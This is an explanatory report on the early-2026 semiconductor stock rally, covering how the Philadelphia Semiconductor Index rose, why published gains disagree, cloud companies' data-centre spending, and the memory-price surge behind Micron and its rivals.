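# The semiconductor stock rally of early 2026 and Michael Burry's bubble warning

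## What rose, when, and by how much

The semiconductor stock rally of early 2026 was a steep rise in the share prices of companies that design chips, make them or build chipmaking machines. The usual measure of the rally is the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX), which tracks 30 large chip companies listed in the United States. The index gained about 66 percent between the end of 2025 and 8 May 2026, while the S&P 500, the broad index of large American companies, gained 8 percent. Most explanations of the gap began with artificial intelligence (AI). A few very large companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and some kinds of chip, especially memory, were in short supply.

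On 8 May the investor Michael Burry, famous for predicting the 2008 American housing crisis, wrote that the market felt "like the last months of the 1999-2000 bubble", according to the Miami Herald's *Michael Burry has a blunt message on the stock market for 2026* (2026). He thought stocks were going up because they had already been going up, on an AI thesis "that everyone thinks they understand".

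Testing that claim means finding out how much of the rise came from higher profits and how much from investors paying more for each dollar of profit. The dates and levels have to be established first, because published figures for the rally differ widely.

### The index and its weights

The Philadelphia Stock Exchange, which Nasdaq now owns, launched the chip index in December 1993. The index consists of the 30 largest eligible companies by market value (share price times number of shares) from two industry groups, semiconductors and production technology equipment (Nasdaq, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index*, 2026). Nvidia, Broadcom, Intel, Micron and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC are members. A foreign company can enter through American depositary receipts, which are certificates that a US bank issues against shares it holds. In that case, only the shares behind the receipts count towards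 the company's size. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, Micron's two big South Korean rivals, trade in Seoul and were outside the index during the rally.

Nasdaq weights the members by market value but caps the largest. The top three may make up at most 12, 10 and 8 percent of the index, and no other company may exceed 4 percent. Nasdaq distributes any excess weight among the smaller members in proportion to their size. At a reset, the top three can hold at most 30 percent of the index, which leaves at least 70 percent for the other 27.

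This had a large effect in 2026 because the biggest company did not rise the most. In the second quarter, Nvidia gained 14.7 percent and Intel 216.4 percent, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026). If the members other than Nvidia had doubled on average, the index would have gained about 90 percent with Nvidia at 12 percent of the index, and about 66 percent with Nvidia at 40 percent. YCharts (2026) shows the Dow Jones US Semiconductors Index up only 25.5 percent for the year on 29 April, including dividends, when the chip index had already gained more than 45 percent without them. The difference in Nvidia's weight is the most likely reason for most of that gap.

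Nasdaq applies the caps only at quarterly resets, and the March reset took effect on the 23rd, a week before the market's low. From then until June the weights drifted with prices, so the fastest-rising stocks counted for more as the rally went on. A company that started at 4 percent of the index and doubled while the index rose by half would have ended at 5.3 percent.

### From January to 8 May

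The chip index closed 2025 at 7,083.13, according to Nasdaq data cited in EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). It rose 13 percent in January to 7,998.5, despite falling 3.9 percent on the last trading day of the month (quote page, *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX) Live*). It then made no further gains for weeks, and Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor* page listed it at 7,863.30 around 20 March.

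By then a war was driving the wider market. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in late February, and the fighting severely restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. Brent crude, the international benchmark, traded at $112.78 a barrel in March, and the S&P 500 lost 5.1 percent that month, according to S&P Global's *Major US stock indexes fall over 5% in March* (2026). On 30 March the index was down 7.3 percent for the year, according to Briefing.com's *After Hours Report* (2026), and more than 9 percent below its record.

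Stocks turned upward the next day, March 31. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 3/31/2026* (2026) reported that hopes of an end to the war lifted the S&P 500 by 2.9 percent to 6,528.52, in its best day since the previous May. Zacks (2026) reported that the chip index rose 6.24 percent that day and that the S&P 500 lost 4.6 percent over the first quarter.

The chip index closed at an estimated 7,590 on 31 March, about 7 percent above its level at the end of 2025. This estimate is its end-of-May level on Nasdaq, 12,829.38, divided by 1.69, since the index rose 69 percent over April and May, according to Bloomberg figures in Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper. Figures from Axios are consistent with the estimate. The index rose 87.8 percent in the second quarter and had more than doubled for the year by 30 June, so it must have been up at least 6.5 percent when the quarter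 began (2 ÷ 1.878 = 1.065).

The jump on 31 March implies that the index had closed near 7,145 the day before, less than 1 percent above where it started the year. A sister index that gives every member the same weight also swung sharply, falling 4.8 percent on 30 March and rising 6.5 percent the next day, according to FRED's *PHLX Semiconductor Equal Weighted Net Total Return Index (NASDAQESOXNR)* (2026), a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

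The chip index closed above 10,000 for the first time on 23 April, at 10,078.57. Texas Instruments rose 16 percent that day on a strong sales forecast, according to Tiger Newspress' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Rises Above 10,000 Mark*. The next day the index closed at 10,513.66 (Google, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector*), its 18th daily gain in a row. By then, the world's top chipmakers had added roughly $3 trillion in market value since the rally began, Sy (2026) estimates in *History in the making*. The index gained more than 10 percent in the week that ended on 8 May, closing at about 11,775.

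The S&P 500 recovered too, to 7,165 on 24 April and a record close of 7,398.93 on 8 May. The May close was 13 percent above the index's 31 March level, while the chip index rose 55 percent over the same period. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) shows how narrow the advance had become on the day of Burry's warning. Micron rose 15.5 percent, the flash-memory maker Sandisk 16.6, Intel 13.9 and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) 11.4. Technology was the only S&P 500 sector to gain more than half a percent, and a version of the S&P 500 that weights all companies equally rose 0.3 percent.

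Relief about the war probably explains the upturn at the end of March better than it explains the weeks that followed. American crude oil settled at $102.92 a barrel on 30 March and still cost $95.39 on 8 May, when US and Iranian forces were again exchanging fire in the Strait of Hormuz. Chip stocks also rose four times as much as the whole market, though investors in all stocks had the same news about Iran.

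The index rose about 4,690 points, from 7,083 to about 11,775. It gained about 510 points in the first quarter and about 4,180 in the 27 trading days from 1 April to 8 May, so roughly nine tenths of the rise came in the second period. The gains were 7 percent and 55 percent respectively, which compound to 66 percent. Practically all of the year's gain came after the low on 30 March.

### Why the published gains disagree

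Press accounts variously put the chip index's rise "since late March" at 32 percent, 50 percent and nearly 70 percent. Based on the index's closing prices, these figures could all be right, or nearly right, depending on the start and end dates used.

| Close | Since 31 December | Since 30 March | Since 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April: 10,078.57 | 42% | 41% | 33% |
| 24 April: 10,513.66 | 48% | 47% | 39% |
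| 8 May: about 11,775 | 66% | 65% | 55% |

The size of the gain depends on the dates used. It was about 33 percent from the close on 31 March to the close on 23 April, but 47 percent, or roughly 50, from the close on 30 March to the close on 24 April. A figure of nearly 70 percent could refer either to the rise from the low to 8 May, with generous rounding, or to the rise over the whole of April and May.

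Starting one day earlier makes a large difference because the index jumped 6.24 percent on 31 March. Percentage gains multiply, so including that day turns a later gain of 55 percent into one of 65 percent. Both starting dates are valid. The 31 March close is the natural base for a quarterly figure, while 30 March is the actual low, and counting from a low always gives the largest gain. The first two columns nearly match by coincidence, because the index was back at about its year-end level on 30 March.

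Reported gains also vary slightly with the time of day. *S&P 500 and Nasdaq notch records, boosted by AI and earnings optimism* (Reuters, 2026) put the second-quarter gain at about 54 percent on 8 May, slightly below the 55 percent that closing levels imply. An earlier version of the story, *S&P 500 and Nasdaq hit records, boosted by AI and earnings optimism* (Usama, 2026), gave the same 54 percent and reported Micron up about 12 percent on the day. Micron closed up 15.5 percent, so Reuters had evidently taken the 54 percent figure before the close. Sy's "up 40 percent in April", as of the 24th, is rounded from 39.

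### Memory chips and their prices

Memory companies led the rally. Memory comes in several kinds, which sell in separate markets. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's fast working memory. It stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second and loses its contents when the power goes off.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of several DRAM chips stacked on top of one another. The stack sits right beside an AI processor and has many more connections than an ordinary memory module, so data reaches the processor much faster. All other DRAM, such as the modules in servers, PCs and phones, is called conventional DRAM.

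HBM is hard to manufacture, and a relatively large share of the output fails. Herald Business reported that as memory makers concentrated their resources on HBM, supply of other memory fell behind demand. A boom in AI processors can therefore raise the price of the memory in a cheap laptop that contains no HBM.

NAND flash keeps its data when the power is off. It is slower than DRAM but costs less per bit, so it is used for storage, mainly in solid-state drives (SSDs). Micron makes both DRAM and NAND flash, while Sandisk makes only NAND flash.

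Memory factories are expensive and take years to build, so a jump in demand mostly raises prices rather than output. Most memory is sold at contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with memory makers, usually each quarter. The spot price, for immediate delivery in the open market, changes from day to day but covers a small share of sales, so a doubling of the spot price does not by itself double a memory maker's revenue. A rise in contract prices does increase revenue, after a delay that depends on when the next round of negotiation takes place.

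Some buyers also sign supply contracts lasting a year or more that fix volumes and sometimes limit price changes. Analysts in the Herald Business report thought these long-term agreements might soften the industry's booms and busts.

### Profit and multiple

A share price is the company's profit per share times its earnings multiple, which is the number of dollars investors pay for each dollar of that profit. Any change in the price therefore splits exactly into two factors:

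(1 + change in price) = (1 + change in profit per share) × (1 + change in multiple)

A share that costs $100 and earns $5 has a multiple of 20. If the price rises to $180 and profit to $7.50, the multiple rises to 24. Profit has grown by 50 percent and the multiple by 20 percent, which together produce the 80 percent rise in price (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8). The two percentages add up to only 70 because the higher multiple also applies to the extra profit. Logarithms can divide the whole rise between profit and the multiple. The logarithm of 1.5 is 69 percent of the logarithm of 1.8, so profit accounts for about 69 percent of the rise and the multiple for about 31 percent.

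Axios reports that Micron's profit for the quarter ending in May rose from $1.91 a share in 2025 to $25.11 in 2026, about 13 times as much. The shares rose 836.5 percent in the 12 months to the end of June, to a little over nine times their earlier price. Investors were therefore paying about 29 percent less for each dollar of that quarter's profit than a year before. On this measure, higher profits more than account for the rise in Micron's shares.

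The identity is true by definition, so it cannot show whether the profits will last. The result also depends on which measure of profit is used. Analysts usually use their profit forecast for the next 12 months, so a price rise based on hopes of future earnings counts as profit growth before the company has earned any of it.

Price-to-earnings multiples can be seriously misleading for memory companies because their profits swing so widely. Bloomberg's figures at the start of June put Micron at about 10 times forecast profit and the chip index at 27, which makes Micron look cheap. But Micron earned $8.7 billion in 2022 and lost $5.8 billion in 2023, after a glut. A low multiple of peak profits can turn out to be a very high multiple of what the company later earns, and investors who remember earlier cycles may be keeping Micron's multiple low for that reason.

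Comparing profit growth with share price gains also requires matching periods. In late April analysts expected first-quarter profits in the semiconductor industry to be 109.2 percent higher than a year before, as Chauhan and Agarwal reported for Reuters. The chip index had by then gained 48 percent for the year. These figures don't establish that profits had grown far more than prices, because the profit growth covers 12 months and the price gain less than four, and share prices at the end of 2025 already reflected some of the growth to come.

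## The cloud companies' spending on data centres

In 2026 the chip companies' largest customers were the cloud companies, which operate the biggest data centres and rent out much of the computing power in them. The main sellers of computing power are Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, builds on a similar scale but mostly for its own use. All four record data centres and their equipment as capital expenditure, meaning spending on assets that last for years.

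Buyer and seller account for the same purchase differently. The chip company counts the whole sale as revenue at about the time it delivers. The buyer spreads the cost over the equipment's working life, which Amazon puts at five to six years for chips and servers. An order for $60 billion of equipment adds $60 billion to the suppliers' revenue at once, but takes only $10 billion to $12 billion a year off the buyer's profit. Both sides can report record profits while spending is rising, but the buyer still has to deduct the rest of the cost in later years.

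### The plans for 2026

| Company | Given in January–February | Given in late April |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200 billion | about $200 billion |
| Microsoft | (spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025) | about $190 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion |

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced the $200 billion on 5 February in a statement that GeekWire quotes. At the end of April, the company still planned to spend that much, according to Shelf Awareness' *Amazon's First Quarter* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had spent $128 billion in 2025. Microsoft's first entry is actual spending for one quarter, not a plan. *Software Sector Feels the Pain as Market's Patience With Microsoft Thins* (DePorre, 2026) described it as a 66 percent jump.

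The April plans total about $710 billion, using the midpoint of each range. Alphabet (2026) said in a June presentation that it expected to spend six times what it had spent in 2022.

The April revisions raised the total for the three companies with comparable figures by only 3 percent, from $505 billion to $520 billion, and little of the increase was for extra chips. Alphabet's finance chief said on its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had raised its range to include investment connected with Intersect, an energy and data-centre developer it had just bought. Meta (2026) attributed its increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to data-centre costs for future years. Microsoft (2026) told analysts that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of its $190 billion.

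Chip investors probably cared more that Alphabet expected its spending to "significantly increase" again in 2027, though it gave no number.

### What chip stocks did on those days

The companies published their plans after the market closed, so the reaction came the next day.

| Trading day | Who had reported | Chip index | The buyers' own shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Microsoft, Meta | +0.2% | Microsoft −10.0%, Meta +10.4% |
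| 5 February, 10:30 am | Alphabet | −1.6% | Alphabet −4.7% |
| 6 February | Amazon | +5.7% | Amazon −5.6% |
| 30 April | all four | +2.3% | Alphabet +10.0%, Amazon +0.8%, Microsoft −3.9%, Meta −8.6% |

On 29 January the chip index recovered from a loss of more than 2 percent, according to Briefing.com's *Mega-cap earnings drive divergence, broader market shows resilience* (2026). A week later, Alphabet's plan lifted chip stocks only briefly, and Briefing.com soon titled an update *Semiconductors quickly cede modest early gains* (2026).

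The only large jump followed Amazon's announcement. In *Dow soars by 1,200 points to top 50,000 for the first time*, Choe (2026) attributed gains of 7.8 percent in Nvidia and 7.1 percent in Broadcom to hopes of continued AI spending. But Nvidia had lost more than 10 percent earlier that week, and Briefing.com's *After Hours Report* described the move as partly a technical rebound and partly a response to the spending plans.

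By spring, investors tended to sell companies that raised their spending and buy the companies that would receive it. The Star's *AI spending splits Big Tech fortunes* (2026) described memory and chip suppliers as the hottest trades on Wall Street at a time when investors were selling Meta and Microsoft over their budgets. Nvidia was an exception. Briefing.com's *Stocks end April at record highs on strong earnings growth* (2026) reported that its shares fell 4.6 percent on 30 April and that some analysts blamed competition from chips that Alphabet and Amazon design themselves. Alphabet had said the evening before that it would start delivering its own AI processors to selected customers' data centres.

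The timing makes it hard to credit the announcements with the rally. The chip index gained about 8 percent, compounded, over the three full days in the table, against 66 percent for the whole period to 8 May. By 6 February the companies had announced more than $500 billion of planned spending, yet the index was lower on 30 March than at the end of January. It then rose 39 percent between 31 March and 24 April, before any of the four companies revised its plans. The rally probably would not have happened without the spending, but investors had known about most of it for two months when the steep rise began.

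### From training models to running them

The same budget can support very different chip companies, depending on what the data centres do. AI models involve two main kinds of computing, training and inference. In training, developers adjust a model's internal numbers by running huge quantities of text and other data through it. In inference, the finished model answers requests. Both rely on AI accelerators, processors built to do many calculations in parallel, of which Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known.

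Spending on training goes mostly to accelerators and the HBM beside them. A training run is one enormous job in which the ordinary processors (CPUs) mostly supply the accelerators with data.

Inference consists of millions of separate jobs. For each conversation, the model keeps a working record of the text so far that grows with the conversation. The accelerator needs quick access to this record, and when HBM fills up, operators can move it to conventional DRAM or SSDs.

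AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, add further load to ordinary servers. These servers do the work between calls to the model, when an agent may search files, query a database or run a program. So each new AI user needs some conventional computing too.

TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm that tracks the memory market, reported in *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (June 2026) that the move towards inference was shifting cloud companies' priorities from AI servers to general-purpose ones. Buyers who had wanted HBM and the largest server memory modules now wanted server modules in a wider range of sizes.

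The cloud companies' own statements are consistent with this. Microsoft expected to be short of GPUs, CPUs and storage until at least the end of 2026. Jassy wrote to Amazon's shareholders that customers who expand their use of AI also use a lot more non-AI services. Customers connecting directly to Alphabet's models increased their use from 10 billion to 16 billion tokens a minute in one quarter. (A token is a small unit of data, often part of a word.) That is a 60 percent increase in inference, though it covers only one kind of customer.

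### How much of the spending was extra machines

Capital expenditure can rise because prices rise, even if a company buys the same amount of equipment. Suppose a company buys 1,000 servers at $100,000 each, and memory makes up $20,000 of the price. The bill is $100 million. If the price of memory triples and nothing else changes, each server costs $140,000 and the bill rises 40 percent to $140 million. Memory's share of the bill rises from 20 to 43 percent.

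TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (25 August 2026) estimated that the big cloud companies' capital expenditure would rise 98 percent in 2026 and that DRAM and NAND flash would account for 47 percent of that spending. It forecast that contract prices would rise about 270 percent for server DRAM and 235 percent for data-centre SSDs.

These figures allow a rough estimate of real growth. If spending in 2025 was 100, spending in 2026 is 198, with 93 going to memory and 105 to everything else. The estimate assumes that the average memory price tripled. Prices rose more than that for server DRAM and SSDs, but HBM contract prices fell in 2026. At the old prices, the memory would have cost 31 and the whole year's purchases 136. The companies would therefore have bought about 36 percent more equipment and buildings while spending 98 percent more. The increase in purchases would be 52 percent if memory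 prices only doubled, and 30 percent if they rose to 3.7 times their old level. Any rise in the price of accelerators or construction would lower all three estimates.

TrendForce's estimate of memory's share may be too high. SemiAnalysis, another research firm, put the share at about 30 percent, according to Digital Today. With tripled prices, that would mean real growth of about 58 percent. Microsoft's own figure implies a still smaller price effect, with higher prices accounting for $25 billion of its $190 billion in spending, or 13 percent. If the same were true of everyone's spending, real growth would be about 72 percent. But Microsoft gave its figure in April, before several more months of price increases, and it may have been comparing prices with a budget that already allowed for some inflation. Real growth was probably between a third and 70 percent, which is very fast for an industry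 of this size but well short of doubling.

TrendForce's analysts expected spending to rise another 50 percent in 2027 and memory's share to reach 68 percent. On the same scale, total spending would be 297 and everything except memory would get 95, which is 9 percent less than in 2026, so memory makers would receive more than the entire increase. The analysts doubted that buyers would simply accept this. They thought cloud companies might have to raise their budgets again to get the AI chips they wanted, or design systems that use less memory.

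Part of the rise in cloud spending therefore reflected higher memory prices. An investor who bought Micron because memory prices were rising, and then took Meta's larger budget as fresh evidence of demand, was counting some of the same dollars twice. The extra money was still real revenue for memory makers, and very profitable, because charging more added almost nothing to their costs. It was much weaker evidence of demand for companies that sell processors or chipmaking machines.

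### Were the orders real?

In a shortage, buyers have a reason to order more than they need. A customer who expects to receive half of an order can double it, or place it with two suppliers, and cancel the surplus when supply improves. Part of the demand then disappears after suppliers have built factories to meet it.

PC makers were clearly stockpiling. Microsoft's Windows sales to them beat its forecast in early 2026 because they "continued to build inventory given increasing memory prices". Microsoft expected those sales to fall by a high-teens percentage in the next quarter, with shrinking inventories accounting for about 6 percentage points of the fall.

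The evidence for data centres is more ambiguous. Jassy reported that two large customers had each asked to buy all of Amazon's 2026 capacity on Graviton, its in-house CPU. He presented this as a sign of strong demand, and it may well be, but the customers could also be hoarding capacity.

The best evidence that the cloud companies were not buying surplus equipment is that they were earning money from new equipment as soon as it was running. Amazon reported earning revenue from new capacity as fast as it could install it, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand. This doesn't rule out excess orders for equipment due in 2027, which nobody could use yet.

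### Where the cash comes from

Until 2026 the cloud companies could pay for their data centres with the cash their businesses generated. Their planned spending for the rest of the year would exceed the cash coming in.

| | Cash from operations, January–March | Capital expenditure, January–March | Average per quarter needed to meet the 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $46.7 billion | $31.9 billion | $53 billion |
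| Alphabet | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $48–51 billion |
| Meta | $32.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $35–42 billion |

Amazon was already close to spending all the cash its business generated. It spent $43.2 billion in the first quarter, and its free cash flow for the latest 12 months, the cash left after capital expenditure, had dropped to $1.2 billion. Jassy said this was because Amazon pays for land, power and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them, so fast growth always reduces cash flow at first.

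The shortfalls look manageable for 2026. If the three companies in the table kept generating cash at the first quarter's rate, they would together fall short by roughly $35–60 billion over the remaining nine months. At the end of March, Alphabet held $126.8 billion in cash and securities, and Meta held $81.2 billion. Cash from operations was also growing, and Microsoft's rose 26 percent over the year. Meta had also freed up cash by halting share buybacks, on which it had spent $12.8 billion in the first quarter of 2025.

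A further large increase in 2027 would be harder to fund this way. Unless cash from operations grew about as fast as spending, the companies would probably have to borrow a larger share of the money. Meta's long-term debt stood at $58.7 billion in March and Alphabet's at $77.5 billion, both small relative to their earnings. But the companies also have other obligations, such as leases. Microsoft took on $4.7 billion of finance leases in the quarter, mainly for large data-centre sites, and these commit it to years of payments much as a loan would.

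### Customers that suppliers help to fund

Another worry is that some suppliers invest in their own customers. If a cloud company puts $10 billion into an AI developer and the developer spends it on renting computers from that cloud company, the money counts as revenue under accounting rules, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. The arrangement works if the developer later finds enough paying users; otherwise the supplier loses both the investment and the customer.

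Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and sells it computing. Microsoft's backlog, the revenue that customers had committed to but it had not yet earned, was $627 billion at the end of March, up 99 percent in a year. Without OpenAI, the backlog grew 26 percent. Those growth rates imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $230 billion, more than a third of the total. OpenAI had also committed to spend over $100 billion with Amazon, and Jassy cited this as evidence that Amazon was not spending "on a hunch".

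Growth of 26 percent without OpenAI is still healthy. Alphabet said that most of its $462 billion cloud backlog came from ordinary cloud contracts. But the backlog had nearly doubled in three months, partly because it now included sales of Alphabet's AI processors, so the total was less settled than its size suggests.

### Whether AI revenue can pay for it

On Microsoft's April call, Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked "who's paying for all this", since neither companies' technology budgets nor the wider economy seemed to be growing much faster. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered that businesses can pay for AI agents out of what they gain from them, such as a lower cost of handling customer complaints or more sales. Mark Moerdler of Bernstein pointed out that capital expenditure was growing much faster than revenue. Amy Hood, the finance chief, replied that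 revenue lags spending, and that about two thirds of the spending went on short-lived equipment such as GPUs and CPUs, which starts earning soonest.

Two thirds of Microsoft's $190 billion in spending for 2026, spread over five to six years, costs $21–25 billion a year, and the remaining third, spread over 15 years, costs about $4 billion a year. The 2026 spending would therefore add roughly $25–30 billion to annual costs before electricity or staff. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year, up 123 percent, an increase of about $20 billion in 12 months. A few more years of growth on that scale could plausibly cover one year's investment, but would not cover several years of investment at this level or higher. The comparison is slightly unfair to Microsoft, because some of the new equipment serves customers who aren't using AI.

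The evidence from profit margins was mixed. The operating margin of Google's cloud business rose from 17.8 to 32.9 percent in a year while its revenue grew 63 percent. Microsoft's cloud gross margin fell to 66 percent, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected about 64 percent the next quarter, mainly because of AI investment and heavier use of the company's coding assistant.

Much depends on a few AI developers, and the best later evidence about them comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In April Jassy cited reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each had revenue approaching $30 billion a year. A securities filing of 2 November showed that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That is an annual rate of $68 billion,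 more than twice the April figure. Anthropic's customers paid for AI on a large scale, at least in the six months after May, despite any doubts that month that they would.

But growth had slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Anthropic had also gone from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that computing power was still scarce.

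The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Cloud companies and other suppliers count commitments like these as backlog. These contracts make a supplier's spending look safe, but their value depends on the AI developer's ability to keep growing.

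## Micron and the shortage of DRAM

Most of the cloud companies' spending on DRAM went to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which together took 90 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Micron is the smallest of the three, but it was the only one in the chip index, which made it the obvious choice for American investors who expected DRAM prices to rise.

These companies had still gone through slumps despite having so few competitors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*, describes the industry's usual cycle, in which high prices lead manufacturers to build too much, the extra supply pushes prices down, and manufacturers cut back until the next shortage. The last glut took Micron from a profit in 2022 to a heavy loss in 2023. All three companies responded by cutting production, and SK Hynix and Micron also cut investment deeply,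 so when AI demand took off, the industry had less new factory space than it might otherwise have had.

No other manufacturer could fill the gap quickly. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT had 7.6 percent of the market in the first quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Its revenue almost doubled in the second quarter, partly because prices rose, but its share was still below 10 percent. Taiwanese companies such as Nanya mostly make older types of DRAM.

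### Why supply could not keep up

DRAM output grew throughout the shortage, but demand grew faster, and HBM took up a growing share of factory capacity. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), from December, forecast that the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, would grow about 20 percent in 2026. By June, the company expected growth in the low to mid 20s in percentage terms.

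Manufacturers make memory chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and a factory can process only so many a month. Micron said in December that HBM had a "3-to-1 trade ratio" with DDR5, the standard DRAM in current servers and PCs. That means one bit of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as three bits of DDR5. HBM needs more capacity because its extra connections take up space and more of the finished product fails. In May a Micron executive said the ratio was above three and rising with each generation of HBM (Otto 2026, *Micron*).

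Suppose a manufacturer processes 100 wafers a month, and each wafer yields one unit of conventional DRAM or a third of a unit of HBM. With 20 wafers assigned to HBM, it produces 80 units of conventional DRAM and 6.7 of HBM. If it moves another 10 wafers to HBM, it produces 70 and 10. HBM output rises by half and conventional output falls by an eighth, so total output falls 8 percent even though the factory still processes 100 wafers. The 3-to-1 ratio comes from Micron, which gains if investors believe the shortage will last, but the effect would be considerable even at 2 to 1.

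Manufacturers also moved conventional DRAM from PCs and phones to servers, where it earned more. According to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), PC memory became more expensive even though demand for PCs was weakening, because suppliers cut their shipments to PC makers at the same time. PC makers who received less than they needed had to pay more to get the rest. In its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), from March, Micron expected data centres to use more than half of all memory bits for the first time in 2026. It thought sales of PCs and smartphones could fall by a low-double-digit percentage, partly for lack of memory.

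Building more factories would ease the shortage, but it takes years. Chipmaking machines need a cleanroom, a hall where the air is filtered to remove nearly all dust, and the existing cleanrooms were full. Micron expected the first wafers from its new factory in Idaho in mid-2027 and from a second one there in late 2028. It broke ground in New York in January 2026 but did not expect supply from that site until 2030 or later. Equipping a finished building also takes time. Micron completed its purchase of a factory site in Tongluo, Taiwan, in March 2026 and planned to ship meaningful quantities from it in mid-2027. On its June earnings call, Micron blamed slow construction on long lead times, a shortage of skilled building workers, permits and the need for more electricity.

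Without new cleanrooms, manufacturers had to produce more in their existing ones, mainly by switching to newer processes that fit more bits on each wafer. But Micron said each switch was adding less than the one before. Nearly all of the supply for 2026 was therefore fixed before the rally began, and extra demand could only raise prices.

Cloud companies had the least reason to refuse higher DRAM prices. A server is useless without memory, so a buyer who has already paid for land, power and AI processors will pay a great deal for it. According to TrendForce, the cloud companies' willingness to accept price increases led other customers to accept them too, because suppliers would otherwise have sold the memory to someone else.

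### Contract prices tripled in half a year

DRAM prices began to rise steeply in late 2025. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45–50 percent in the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). They rose another 93–98 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and on 31 March TrendForce forecast a further rise of 58–63 percent in the second quarter.

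A memory module that cost a large buyer $100 at the end of 2025 would have cost $305–323 by the middle of 2026, after price increases of 93–98% in the first quarter and 58–63% in the second. By then, prices were 4.4 to 4.8 times their September 2025 level.

The second-quarter figure is a forecast. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* (2026) later reported that the industry's revenue rose 59.5 percent while the volume shipped grew "only modestly," but it did not give a single percentage for the actual price increase. If volume grew 3 percent, the average price of all DRAM rose about 55 percent. HBM prices rose less than the average, so conventional DRAM prices must have risen more, which fits the forecast. Micron's DRAM prices rose by a percentage in the low 60s between its quarter ending in February and the one ending in May.

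TrendForce had greatly underestimated the earlier increases in DRAM prices. It first forecast a rise of 8–13 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025, then raised this to 18–23 percent by late October. On 2 February, it raised its original forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from 55–60 percent to 90–95 percent in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). Investors who relied on published forecasts therefore got good news repeatedly, at least until March.

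The 31 March forecast came out hours before the American market opened on the day chip stocks turned upwards. It may have helped memory shares, but hopes of peace with Iran better explain a jump in the whole market. The steepest quarterly increase in DRAM prices was already over by then, and the chip index had gained only 7 percent that quarter.

### Ordinary memory made the money

HBM contract prices fell in 2026, even though HBM gets most of the attention in accounts of AI memory. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) had predicted this in October, when all three large manufacturers were already competing to sell HBM3E, the main generation of HBM at the time, and buyers had plenty in stock. Timing also mattered, because Micron had agreed the price and volume of its entire 2026 HBM supply by mid-December, before the largest increases in conventional DRAM prices.

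TrendForce's figures on revenue show who benefited. The percentages in brackets are shares of the whole market.

| DRAM revenue | October–December 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Ratio, last to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $19.3 billion (36.0%) | $37.3 billion (38.5%) | $61.0 billion (39.4%) | 3.2 |
| SK Hynix | $17.2 billion (32.1%) | $28.0 billion (28.8%) | $38.6 billion (24.9%) | 2.2 |
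| Micron | $12.0 billion (22.4%) | $21.8 billion (22.4%) | $36.0 billion (23.3%) | 3.0 |
| Whole industry | $53.6 billion | $97.0 billion | $154.7 billion | 2.9 |

SK Hynix, the company that depended most on HBM, grew the least. *三星2026年Q2夺回DRAM全球第一，市占39%重登王座* (李, 2026) cites figures from Counterpoint, another research firm, that show SK Hynix's share of the market falling from 39 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 26 percent a year later, slightly above TrendForce's figure. Counterpoint attributed the drop to lower HBM prices and to long-term agreements that SK Hynix had signed early, some of which limited how far its prices could rise. Samsung sold more conventional DRAM and gained the most.

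SK Hynix (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of 52.6 trillion won, three times that of a year earlier. Operating profit was 37.6 trillion won (about $25 billion), or 72 percent of revenue. The Korea Times (2026) compared this margin with 58 percent at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors and has far less direct competition than SK Hynix.

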